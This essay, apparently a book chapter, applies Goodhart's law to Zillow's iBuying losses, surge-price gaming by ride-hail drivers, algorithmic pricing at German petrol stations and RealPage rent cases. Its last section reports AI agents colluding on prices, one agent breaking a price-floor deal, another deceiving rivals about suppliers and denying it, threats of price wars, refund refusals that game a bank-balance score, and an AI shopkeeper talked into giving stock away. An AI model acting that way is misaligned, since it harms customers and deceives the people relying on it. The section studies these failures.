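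### Lucky errors and informed owners

Full Stack Economics compares Zillow to someone who misses a fantasy football draft, in which participants take turns choosing real players. The website picks for the absent participant from a ranked list. The others take the players the list underrates, so the absent participant ends up with the ones it overrates. Zillow likewise tended to buy the homes it had overvalued, even if its estimates were right on average. On this reading, the failure was a regressional Goodhart effect, a form of the optimizer's curse.

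Amit Seru, a finance professor at Stanford, puts more weight on what the owners knew. In *Flip Flop*, Kiger (2021) reports his argument that a formula misses features such as noise levels and badly kept neighbouring gardens. Owners of unusually good homes will reject an offer based on the average, while owners of homes with hidden flaws will gladly take it. Economists call this adverse selection. It fits the adversarial type because the owners have their own goal and benefit from Zillow's reliance on its estimate, although they do nothing to distort that estimate.

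A simple calculation shows how expensive adverse selection can be. Suppose that Zillow's offers equal the true value of each home on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 8 per cent. Owners know the true value and accept only offers above it. Half of them accept, and the average overpayment is

8 × √(2/π) ≈ 6.4 per cent.

An error of this size is realistic. Zillow reported a median error of 6.9 per cent for homes that were not on the market, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 per cent if the errors are normally distributed. The pricing experts were presumably more accurate than that.

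Cutting every offer by 6.4 per cent would not solve the problem. Only 21 per cent of owners would still accept, and they would own the most overvalued homes, so Zillow would still overpay by 4.5 per cent on average. The main practical difference between the regressional and adversarial readings is whether shrinkage would work. It would correct Zillow's forecasts if luck alone decided which homes the company bought, but informed owners react to the lower offers.

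An iBuyer can make money only because owners will accept a lower price for a quick sale. Suppose they accept up to 5 per cent less than their home is worth, and the offers are on average 5 per cent below the true value. If the errors have a standard deviation of 8 per cent, as before, half of the owners accept and the company pays on average 1.4 per cent more than the homes are worth. If the standard deviation is 4 per cent, it pays 1.8 per cent less.

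Seru recommends that iBuyers stick to standard homes, which are easier to value. He and three colleagues studied sales from 2013 to 2018 and found that iBuying was profitable only for homes that were easy to value and resell. According to Seru, Zillow entered the market late and bought homes that were less standard to gain market share. This makes adverse selection a plausible cause of the loss, but it does not establish how many of the homes had flaws that Zillow missed.

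### A market outside the data

The failure can be read as extremal Goodhart because the housing market during the pandemic was so unusual that models trained on earlier sales had little relevant data to learn from. John Wake, an estate agent and analyst in Phoenix since 2003, told WIRED that he knew nobody in the spring of 2020 who had predicted the boom that followed.

Kahn describes a Bank of America study of more than 300 homes that Zillow had listed for sale. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied that the homes had gained 27 per cent a year since their previous sale, while prices in the city had risen by an average of 6 per cent a year over five years. The two figures cover different periods, so the comparison probably exaggerates the overpayment. Zillow's asking prices in Austin, which were 7 per cent below what it had paid, are clearer evidence that it overpaid. Demand was also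 cooling. Sales of homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000 were 48 per cent higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth later fell to about 3 per cent.

The timing complicates this reading. When the boom first pushed the market beyond the data behind Zillow's models, the models underestimated how fast prices would rise. Zillow's offers were too low, so it lost deals rather than money. The large losses came after it had raised its offers and price growth had slowed. An outside event also caused much of the failure, as with surge pricing during a siege, so the extremal label fits only loosely.

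### Estimates that change prices

Zestimates may also influence the prices they are supposed to predict, which would be a causal failure. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, tracked homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Zillow updated its algorithm in April, June and October 2019, which abruptly changed most Zestimates although the homes had not changed. Fu and colleagues used these jumps to separate the effect of a Zestimate from everything else that affects a home's price.

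A 1 per cent higher Zestimate raised the owner's asking price by 0.73 per cent. After the home was listed, a 1 per cent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08 per cent for a given asking price. Zillow then used both prices to update its estimates for that home and for similar ones.

The two booksellers' programs formed a similar loop, but their multipliers had a product greater than one, so each round raised prices further. Here each effect is less than one, so an error shrinks at every stage, and averaging over several comparable homes reduces it further. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, errors soon died out. The shock of March 2020 tested this in the real market by pushing prices up in some neighbourhoods and down in others for no lasting reason. Those gaps disappeared within months.

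The loop would also have helped Zillow as a seller. An inflated Zestimate tends to raise the resale price a little, which reduces the loss on a home that Zillow overvalued. A more worrying possibility is that thousands of Zillow's own purchases at generous prices entered the model as evidence of rising values. Fu and colleagues studied an earlier period, so their results cannot show whether this happened in 2021.

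### Managers with a target

The shareholders' complaint blames people more than software. By early 2021 Zillow was missing its home-buying targets and falling behind its main competitor, Opendoor. The head of Zillow Offers reportedly told a meeting, "This is code red." Zillow concluded that its algorithm was underestimating price growth. In June it announced an improved Zestimate, but according to the complaint it had also begun a programme called Project Ketchup.

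Under this programme, Zillow allegedly added a margin to the prices that its algorithm and analysts recommended. The margin averaged between 4 and 8 per cent from about June to August 2021, according to the District Court's 2022 order. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the increases and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after them. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) recounts that Zillow also cut what it paid for renovations and that many contractors refused the work. Unsold homes piled up, leaving the company more exposed to a slowdown.

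These are allegations, which the judge had to treat as true when deciding whether the case could continue. The shareholders also had a financial interest in blaming executives instead of the market. Zillow replied that the increases were no different from other adjustments to its pricing models, and that it was responding to existing demand. In October 2026 it agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement, which still needed a judge's approval, makes a trial unlikely. Outside the lawsuit, Bloomberg's *Zillow's zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble* supports the central claim, reporting that Zillow had changed its algorithms to bid higher and won so many homes that it had to stop making offers.

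Raising the offers could have seemed reasonable at the time. Zillow's chief operating officer told investors in September 2021 that the company aimed for a margin within 2 percentage points of zero on each home. In the second quarter it had earned 5.76 per cent, largely because prices had risen while it owned the homes. If prices had kept rising at the same rate, offers 4 to 8 per cent higher would have reduced that margin to between +1.8 and −2.2 per cent, almost exactly the target range, but prices did not keep rising at that rate.

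This account also describes a Goodhart effect, but here the proxy is the number of homes bought. That number is a reasonable sign of a healthy business as long as the offers are sensible, because it reflects owners' demand for the service. Once managers raise offers to increase the number, it mostly reflects how much the company is willing to pay. This resembles the metric-manipulation form of causal Goodhart, except that the manipulation also damaged the goal. If Zillow rewarded managers for volume, it was also a cobra effect. Either way, the managers were doing the optimising, and they overrode the pricing algorithm to do it.

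### Companies that stayed in the business

Opendoor faced the same national market and did not shut down. Blake (2021) reports in *Groundhog Day* that Opendoor sold 5,988 homes in the third quarter of 2021, 72 per cent more than in the second, and that its revenue rose by 91 per cent to $2.3 billion. Opendoor was still losing money. Zillow sold about half as many homes that quarter and bought more than three for each one it sold.

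This comparison weakens the purely extremal explanation, since the strange market affected both companies. It fits better with Seru's view that Opendoor and Redfin, another iBuyer, had done reasonably well by concentrating on standard homes. But Opendoor also resold its homes faster, and a company that owns a home for two months is less exposed to price changes than one that owns it for six. One quarter of results is not enough to tell whether Opendoor did better because it chose better homes or because it organised its renovations better.

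Full Stack Economics expected Zillow's exit to help its competitors and hurt owners selling their homes. With one fewer bidder, the competitors could offer less and leave themselves a margin for homes they overvalued.

### Can people apply the four types consistently?

The disagreement over Zillow may come partly from the classification itself. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post about Garrabrant's original scheme, argues that the adversarial type is too broad. Zillow's case supports this, since an owner who accepts a generous offer and a manager who chases a bonus could both count as adversarial, although they have little else in common. The post also points out that the adversarial type is defined by who is involved, while the others are defined by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the types do not overlap.

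Its other main criticism is that regressional Goodhart may not be an example of Goodhart's law at all, because selecting on the measure does not make it worse. For example, height was already an imprecise measure of basketball ability before anyone used it to pick players. The post favors reserving Goodhart's name for failures that involve more than this existing imprecision.

Whether the objection applies to Zillow depends on how the company used its estimates. They stay useful for ranking homes, because a home with a higher estimate is still probably worth more, but they get worse for setting prices. In the 8 per cent example, estimates that are right on average for all homes are 6.4 per cent too high for the homes Zillow buys.

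In a reply to the post, Manheim agrees that the adversarial type needed more work. He argues that every failure involving several parties is one of the single-party failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, adverse selection is the regressional effect with the owners doing the selecting, so the labels "regressional" and "adversarial" can both apply.

Another forum user tried to sort everyday cases in which agreement is a poor sign of being right, such as powerful people hearing more agreement than they deserve. The user classified this case as adversarial, then causal, then regressional and finally adversarial again. A reader responded with a rule: a regressional measure fails as soon as someone optimises it, while an extremal one works until it reaches very high values. As an example of the regressional type, the reader described a person who wants an empty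 inbox and sets up a filter that deletes all incoming email. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that metric manipulation, which is causal.

Two people's difficulty choosing a label is weak evidence that the scheme is unreliable. A better test would be to have several people classify the same incidents independently and count how often they agree. Some disagreement would not count against the scheme, since Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the types often occur together.

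### Which single change would have removed the loss?

Another approach is to set the labels aside and ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. Each explanation of Zillow's loss suggests a different change to consider.

| Explanation | Single change | Probable effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Zillow lowers its forecasts to allow for lucky errors | Some reduction, limited by owners' reactions |
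| Adversarial | Owners know no more about their homes than Zillow does | Uncertain, possibly large |
| Extremal | Prices keep rising as they did in the spring | Large |
| Causal | Zillow stops publishing Zestimates | Small |
| Managers' target | Zillow offers what its models and analysts recommend | Large |

The case for the last change is that Zillow's expected losses were about the same size as the alleged increases in its offers. Kahn reports that Zillow expected to lose 5 to 7 per cent on its homes, and the alleged increases were 4 to 8 per cent. But the second-quarter margin suggests that if prices had kept rising, the same offers might have roughly broken even. A loss of that size required both the higher offers and the slowdown, so the test identifies two causes instead of one.

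This can happen even in a much simpler market. In the earlier example, owners accept up to 5 per cent less for speed. If the company raises its offers by 6 percentage points, from 5 per cent below the true value to 1 per cent above it, the share of owners who accept rises from 50 to 77 per cent, and the average overpayment rises from 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. On 1,000 offers for homes worth $400,000 each, the company loses $12.7 million. Without the increase, it would lose $2.8 million. With the increase, it would lose $3.1 million if 77 per cent of owners still accepted but didn't know whether their offers were too high. Either change removes more than three-quarters of the loss, so neither the managers nor the owners are the sole cause.

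The test is still useful for ruling explanations out. It gives little support to the feedback from published Zestimates, which the other evidence also suggests was weak. It also shows which records would help. Zillow made offers on many homes whose owners declined and later sold to someone else. Comparing those sale prices with Zillow's original estimates, before any increase, would separate several of the explanations:

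- If the estimates were too high for the homes Zillow bought and too low for the ones it didn't, selection was at work.
- If they were too high for both groups from the summer of 2021 onwards, the market had changed.
- If they were about right for both, the increases caused the overpayment.

Zillow may have overpaid because its pricing errors happened to favor some sellers, or because owners knew about defects that its algorithm missed. Distinguishing between these explanations would require one more comparison, between the defects Zillow's contractors found in the homes it bought and those in similar homes that other buyers chose.

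## Observation of live markets: gaming by drivers and pricing among rivals

The homeowners who may have profited from Zillow's pricing errors acted individually, but some ride-hailing drivers have worked together to raise the price an app sets. Petrol stations and landlords that use pricing software may also have coordinated, perhaps without intending to. The company that runs the app can lose money when drivers coordinate, while sellers who coordinate through their own software tend to gain at their customers' expense.

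### Drivers who log off together

*Hands on the Wheel* (Mohlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) examines how Uber drivers respond to management by software. Drivers guessed at how the system worked, resisted it, switched to competing apps and gamed it. According to the University of Warwick, the researchers interviewed drivers in London and New York and analysed 1,012 posts on the forum UberPeople. In one exchange, a driver told the others to "stay logged off until surge". Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week.

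The best-known case is at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. In May 2019, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described a car park where 120 to 150 drivers waited for the evening rush. Several times a night, they switched off their apps for a minute or two, so the software detected no drivers nearby and raised the fare. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, quotes one driver who said they did this five minutes before a plane landed. The surge reached $10, $12 or sometimes $19 before they all came back online to collect it.

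This version requires less trust than the earlier example, in which 20 of 50 drivers stayed offline and earned nothing. At the airport, everyone goes back online, so nobody has to give up a fare for the others. The drivers also wait in the same car park, which makes it easier to agree on a time.

Nobody outside the companies knows how common the practice is. Uber told Youn that it was "neither widespread or permissible" and that technical safeguards helped prevent it. Lyft warned that it could remove drivers who did it. Salon (2019) reported a month later that drivers elsewhere in the United States had told similar stories. The column *Your Private Driver* dismissed the 2017 research, arguing that drivers had long talked about switching off together but had never done it.

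Forum posts can't settle this. The researchers told Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, that drivers often echoed each other's stories, so a thousand posts may describe far fewer events. The airport reports are better evidence because the drivers described a routine at a particular place, but they are still only the drivers' accounts. Zalmanson told Youn that only Uber could identify such episodes with near certainty.

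### When the app has a reason to stop it

Tripathy's *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies* models drivers who log off together and finds that they are most likely to do so when riders are moderately sensitive to waiting. The platform can benefit if riders keep requesting rides despite the higher fares, so Uber may not always want to look for this behavior. But *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) finds that the practice can seriously harm both the platform and its customers, especially when potential demand is large and few drivers are nearby.

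They propose paying drivers so that total driver earnings rise with the number of drivers available. In the earlier example, the drivers together take home 900 if 20 log off and 750 if all 50 work. The app would need to pay at least another 150, or 3 per ride, to remove the incentive to log off. That would reduce its income from 250 to 100, while the switch-off raises it to 300. An app that maximises this hour's revenue would not pay the bonus, even if stranded riders later left for a competitor.

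Bai and colleagues recommend designing pay as though all drivers might collude, because the precaution costs little if few of them do, while ignoring widespread collusion can cost a lot. Tripathy also considers a cheaper remedy, a freeze period during which a driver who has logged off cannot log back on. A 15-minute freeze would make the airport drivers miss the passengers they were waiting for, but it would also penalise a driver who had logged off to use the toilet.

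### Why a doubled fare rewards refusing short trips

A driver acting alone can also exploit surge pricing by refusing some of the trips offered. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) explains why this increases the driver's earnings when the app multiplies fares. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university, and the paper sets out the theory behind a change Uber made to drivers' pay.

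Suppose a driver earns 50 cents a minute at normal fares and $1 a minute on any trip that starts during a surge. The surge will end in ten minutes. The app offers a ten-minute trip now. If the driver refuses, it will offer a 40-minute trip five minutes later.

A driver who accepts the short trip earns $10, then at most $17.50 from 35 minutes at normal fares. Refusing it earns the driver $40 over the same 45 minutes, because the long trip keeps paying double after the surge ends. Suppose instead that the app pays the normal fare plus a fixed $12.50 for any trip that starts during the surge. It still pays a total of $50 for one short trip and one long one, but accepting the short trip is now the driver's best choice.

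| Driver's choice | Earnings with doubled fares | Earnings with $12.50 added |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the 10-minute trip | $27.50 | $35.00 |
| Refuse it and wait for the 40-minute trip | $40.00 | $32.50 |

With the added amount, accepting is also better if the long trip comes first.

Garg and Nazerzadeh prove the general result with a model in which surges start and stop at random. If conditions never changed, paying by the minute would give drivers no reason to refuse short trips, since refusing means waiting without pay. Once surges come and go, a short trip can use up the time in which the driver might have found a long one at the surge rate. The pay that removes this temptation, for a trip of length τ, has the form

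mτ + z·q(τ),

where m and z are constants and q(τ) is the probability that the surge is off when the trip ends. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them last an hour, q is about 45 per cent for a ten-minute trip, 73 per cent for a half-hour trip and just under 80 per cent for an hour. Because q levels off, a fixed amount comes close to the exact formula.

A fixed amount is not always better than a multiplier. Multiplied fares work well if a surge lasts most of the day, because conditions then barely change during a trip. Drivers also have an incentive to refuse long trips at normal times, because they might miss the next surge. If surges pay far more than normal periods, no formula for normal fares can remove that incentive.

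Garg and Nazerzadeh analysed 503,383 trips from early 2017 by RideAustin, a non-profit service in Texas that multiplied its fares during surges. They matched each driver who took a trip with another who seemed to be free nearby, and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. Even during heavy surges, drivers would often have earned more by refusing short trips. The researchers then simulated replacing the multiplier with a fixed addition to each fare, keeping total spending at each surge level the same and assuming that drivers would behave as before. During heavy surges, this made short trips worth about $15 an hour more to drivers.

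Drivers' refusal of short trips fits the adversarial type, although Garg and Nazerzadeh don't use Goodhart's terms. Uber wants drivers to accept every request, but a multiplied fare pays them to spend as many minutes as possible at the surge rate. The refusals are a cobra effect because Uber itself provides the reward.

### What Uber changed

Uber began replacing the multiplier with a dollar amount, adjusted for very long trips. A driver who used to see "1.6x" on the map would now see something like "$7.80". This changed only what drivers earned, so Uber's demand forecast and riders' fares, which the app sets separately, could stay the same. A better forecast would not have solved the problem, because the driver in the example gains by refusing the short trip even if the app predicts every request correctly.

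The new formula also leaves drivers a reason to log off together. Adding a fixed amount to each fare reduces what they gain by choosing between trips during a surge, but not what they gain by causing one. The airport drivers described their surges in dollars, which suggests that Uber had already made the change there. Each driver who came back online could collect the full added amount, even on a short trip.

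Uber's *Keeping you in the driver's seat* announced in January 2020 that, after a new state law, California drivers would see a trip's destination before accepting it and surge pay would again be a multiple of the fare. These changes were short-lived. In Garg and Nazerzadeh's model, drivers who know a trip's length and receive multiplied fares have a reason to reject short trips.

In April 2021, Uber restored the dollar amount (*Upcoming changes to the driver app*, 2021). An update to that post mentioned a 56 per cent rise in pick-up times in California, and Uber began showing trip details in advance only to drivers who had accepted at least five of their last ten requests. The longer pick-up times are consistent with drivers refusing trips, but they are weak evidence of it because Uber had also let drivers set their own fare multipliers and stopped giving riders a fixed price in advance,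 and all of this happened during the pandemic.

Uber has since made pay harder to predict. Uber's *More choice on trip requests* describes fares that drivers see in advance, which can depend on demand at the destination as well as time and distance. Long trips now generally pay less and short ones more. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) quotes Sam Vance, a driver in Ohio who used to estimate his pay in advance but now found "no rhyme or reason to it".

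A formula that drivers can't work out is harder to exploit, but Zalmanson told Youn that drivers sometimes try to game the app because they can't understand it and suspect that it is cutting their wages. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the dispute has reached court in Amsterdam, in a case on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. It also reports a claim that affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021.

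### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the stations' prices to study what happened when rivals adopted it. Nobody had published a list of stations that used the software, so to identify adopters they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available.

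Comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it when its local market was already changing. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters. If a brand adopts the software across its network, each of its stations becomes more likely to use it, regardless of conditions in that station's local market.

An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that margins rose only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, they rose only if both adopted. A summary of the working paper by Assad and the same co-authors gives the sizes:

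- Adoption raised margins by 9 per cent at stations with local competition.
- In two-station markets, margins did not change if one station adopted.
- If both adopted, margins rose by 28 per cent.

If a station earned 8 cents on each litre, a 28 per cent increase would raise that to about 10.2 cents. A driver paying €1.40 a litre might not notice the difference, but it would be a large gain for the station.

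Stations with no competitors did not benefit from the software, and neither did the first of two rivals to adopt it. Both should have benefited if the software simply forecast demand or tracked costs better, which suggests that the gain came from how the two rivals' programs responded to each other. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition". They had no direct evidence that any station or software company broke the law. Researchers cannot tell from price data alone whether the programs learned to avoid undercutting each other, but they have studied this more directly in simulations.

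### RealPage and the landlords

In the German case, researchers inferred coordination from prices, whereas American tenants have alleged it in lawsuits. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants began suing RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the tenants claimed the software enabled landlords to collude to raise rents.

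In July 2026, the tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements totalling $359.9 million. Strupp, citing a filing of 15 October, reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved them as fair and adequate. The settlements cover people who rented homes in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

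Governments have brought their own cases. Two landlords in Washington, D.C. paid $1.4 million in a settlement and promised to change how they set rents (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). The city later reached deals worth $9.3 million with two more landlords (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). LivCor, owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*).

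Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so these payments are weak evidence that the software raised rents. A legal expert told Strupp that the main settlement is "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

### Intent, adoption dates and the price that nobody charged

The airport drivers explained their intentions on camera, but the reports contain no record of what fares would have been if the drivers had stayed online. Some of the surge might have happened anyway because a plane was about to land, and only the apps' records could show how much of it the drivers caused.

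The petrol stations' prices are public, but their intentions are unknown, and even the adoption dates are estimates. A station that changed its prices for another reason, such as a new manager, could count as an adopter, and one that used the software to make only small changes might not. Using headquarters decisions reduces the risk of confusing cause and effect, but it assumes that a brand changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time. In the grocery experiment, standard statistical corrections failed to reproduce the results of random prices, which is a reason for caution here.

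The main dispute in the rent cases is what tenants would have paid without the software. Singer (2026), in *Battling an Army of Price-Setters*, complains that the economist Paul Krugman attributed rising rents to demand for home offices and ignored rival landlords' use of a common pricing algorithm. Both could have raised rents, and a trial might have produced an estimate of each effect, but the settlements ended the tenants' claims against the companies that signed them.

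A randomised trial would help, but it would have to cover whole markets, because the German results suggest that giving pricing software to only one of two neighbouring petrol stations would have no effect. A researcher would need to choose towns at random and give the software to every station in them, which might harm motorists and break competition law.

### Is coordinated pricing a Goodhart failure?

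If the tenants' allegations are true, the software raised revenue, as intended, and the landlords became richer. The tenants were worse off, but there was no Goodhart effect because the proxy and the landlords' own goal rose together, as with the airlines that stopped selling bargain fares.

On this view, coordinated pricing is a failure of competition policy. Singer's criticism of corporate pricing is consistent with this, since he thinks personalised pricing benefits firms and harms buyers. Giving a landlord a better proxy for profit would only make the software more effective at what harms tenants. Protecting them would require rules on what competitors may share and how they may use it.

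But owners usually want a lawful business as well as a profitable one, so software that raises revenue through illegal coordination has failed them too. If the penalties are large enough, it fails even when judged on profit alone. Suppose a landlord has 10,000 flats that rent for $1,500 a month, and coordination raises rents by 1 per cent for seven years. The landlord earns an extra $12.6 million. A $7 million settlement would leave it ahead, before lawyers' fees and any damage to its reputation, but a $15 million settlement would leave it worse off than if it had never used the software.

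For an owner who cares only about money, then, the same program can succeed or fail depending on how strictly governments enforce the law. For an owner who would not knowingly break the law for any amount of money, the program fails as soon as the illegal coordination begins, whether or not anyone discovers it. One way to tell these owners apart is to ask whether they would switch the software off on learning that the extra profit came from weaker competition. Only an owner who would switch it off has suffered a Goodhart effect.

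If pricing among rivals produces a Goodhart effect, it seems closest to the causal type. A petrol station's margin is a reasonable measure of how well it is run while its neighbour competes for the same customers. Once the two stations' pricing programs stop undercutting each other, the margin can rise even if neither station is run any better. An owner who checks only the margin will credit the software with good forecasts. This differs from metric manipulation in the strict sense because the station does earn the extra money.

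A regulator could also treat profit as society's proxy for how well firms serve their customers, and argue that profit stops being a good proxy when firms coordinate. This helps explain why competition law exists, but it judges the landlords' software by society's goal, even though the software was not setting rents on society's behalf.

The drivers at Reagan National were competing sellers who acted together to raise a price, much as the landlords are accused of doing. Their case fits the adversarial type more easily because the algorithm belonged to Uber and Lyft, whose riders paid higher fares during a shortage the drivers had faked. The adversarial label would be doubtful, though, if the companies gained from the higher fares and lost no customers.

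## Trials of learning algorithms and language-model agents that set prices

The German petrol prices could not show whether the stations' programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. In a simulated market, researchers know the competitive price and can repeat the simulation many times. They can also replace a simple program with a more capable one and see whether it fails differently.

### Programs that learn by trial

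Many of these simulations use the Bertrand competition model, in which sellers choose prices and customers decide where to buy. In its most competitive form, two sellers offer identical goods and the one with the lower price gets every customer. Suppose each unit costs the sellers $1, and 100 customers will each pay up to $3 for one. If both sellers charge $3, each serves 50 customers and makes a $100 profit. Either could cut its price to $2.90, serve all 100 customers and make $190. The other would then have a reason to go lower, and in theory the price falls until it is barely above $1.

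Calvano and co-authors (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices. Each program estimates the long-run profit from each price and revises its estimates after every round, so it can learn that a price cut today leads to lower prices later. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents, summarises their finding that independent Q-learning programs can settle above the competitive price without communicating. How stable these prices are depends on the timing of price changes and what each program can observe.

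Most other standard learning methods do compete. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven of them in every combination for ten million rounds, using the harsh form of the model. Prices ended near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, and in five of the seven pairings with it. None of the methods was Q-learning, and Calvano and co-authors used products that differed from each other, so both results can be right.

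When two UCB programs faced each other, the price stayed 93 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum. UCB favours prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried, so two copies may test the same prices at the same time. In the example above, each copy would record profits of $100 at $3 and $95 at $2.90, although a copy that cut its price to $2.90 while the other stayed at $3 would earn $190. If this happened, the rival's price confounded the records and the error is causal, though the sellers' owners would probably welcome it.

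Programs that learned only from their own profits took between 100,000 and ten million rounds to settle, or between ten weeks and 19 years for a shop that changed its price every minute. Pairs of programs that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned settled within 10,000 rounds, or about a week at that rate.

### Language models that hold prices up

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had large language models set prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they did so because earlier programs are a less practical threat, since they often need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them. Language models can start work from written instructions. In the experiments by Fish and co-authors, the models kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had designed them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes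 to the wording of the instructions could affect how high prices went.

Whether language-model agents keep prices high depends on how they set prices as well as on their instructions. Bichler and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, the model receives the full list of recent prices, including its rival's, and chooses a single price every round. Two such agents can keep prices high even when their goods are identical. In the second, the model receives a summary of its results and updates its plan only every 25 rounds, giving each possible price a probability. An ordinary program then draws prices from that plan, which takes much less computation than running the model every round. Two agents of this second kind gradually move towards the competitive price.

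The difference seems to come from how each agent searches. An agent that sees the full price history can easily recognise and copy a high price. An agent working from summaries mostly keeps its previous plan, favours prices that recently earned well and tries only a few higher ones. When a high price fails, the agent lowers its price.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. The objection is reasonable, but Bichler and colleagues found that some pairs of different agents also keep prices above cost. In these pairs, one agent sets a high price, the other learns to sell just below it, and the first occasionally cuts its price to win back some customers.

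As with the landlords' software, high prices benefit the sellers, so they are a Goodhart effect only for an owner who wants to compete lawfully. Such an owner could find nothing about coordination in the agent's instructions and still be running one of the high-price arrangements.

### Customers who talk the price down

A language model can also talk to its customers, which gives them a new way to exploit it. In Project Vend, the testing company Andon Labs let an AI run a real vending machine in the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reports that the first agent gave products away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body. Later models did better, and by the end of 2025 the best could run a vending machine at a profit.

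PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that staff in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom talked another AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory.

These customers were adversaries in the everyday sense, but giving away a PlayStation lowers the shop's bank balance. If the balance is the proxy, the proxy and the goal fell together, so there was no Goodhart effect. Human approval is a better candidate for the proxy, because developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can teach a model to agree too readily. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses an overly agreeable model as an example of adversarial Goodhart, with the training signal as the adversary. In a shop, customers can exploit that agreeableness, much as hotel guests might abandon bookings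 to get a discount.

The later profits suggest that more capable agents are harder to talk into discounts. But they could also come from better purchasing, or from office workers losing interest in tricking the machine.

### A price floor of $2.15

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents manage vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email and trade with each other. A game in July 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

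Customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If the three sellers had split sales of 300 bottles equally at $2.15, each would have earned $65. By charging a cent less, Sol could sell all 300 and earn $192.

This fits the adversarial type well. The other agents used the agreed floor to predict what Sol would charge, and Sol, which had its own goal, made the floor a misleading guide. A pricing program that relies on a competitor's announcements can be misled in the same way. Futurism reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, misled its rivals about costs by deliberately sending them to expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later.

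Betrayal did not clearly decide who won. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Some accounts, including Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), name Opus 5 the winner. The Vending Times article credits it with $11,182, which was its average when it ran a machine without competitors.

Other agreements lasted longer. Claude World describes how Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Opus 4.8 joined one agreement and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened competitors with a price war if they broke such deals.

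### Agents that refuse refunds

The third possible adversary is the agent itself. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a year. According to its instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and answers refund requests.

Refusing a refund raises the balance immediately, but in a real shop it may also drive customers away, as the catalogue retailer's deep discounts did. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price among the factors that determine simulated sales, but not how the machine treated earlier customers. If that treatment has no effect in the simulation, an agent that refuses 200 refunds of $3 gains $600 and loses no later sales. In a real shop, if 40 of those customers had each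 been spending $4 a week at a 50 per cent margin and stopped buying, the lost profit would exceed $600 in less than eight weeks.

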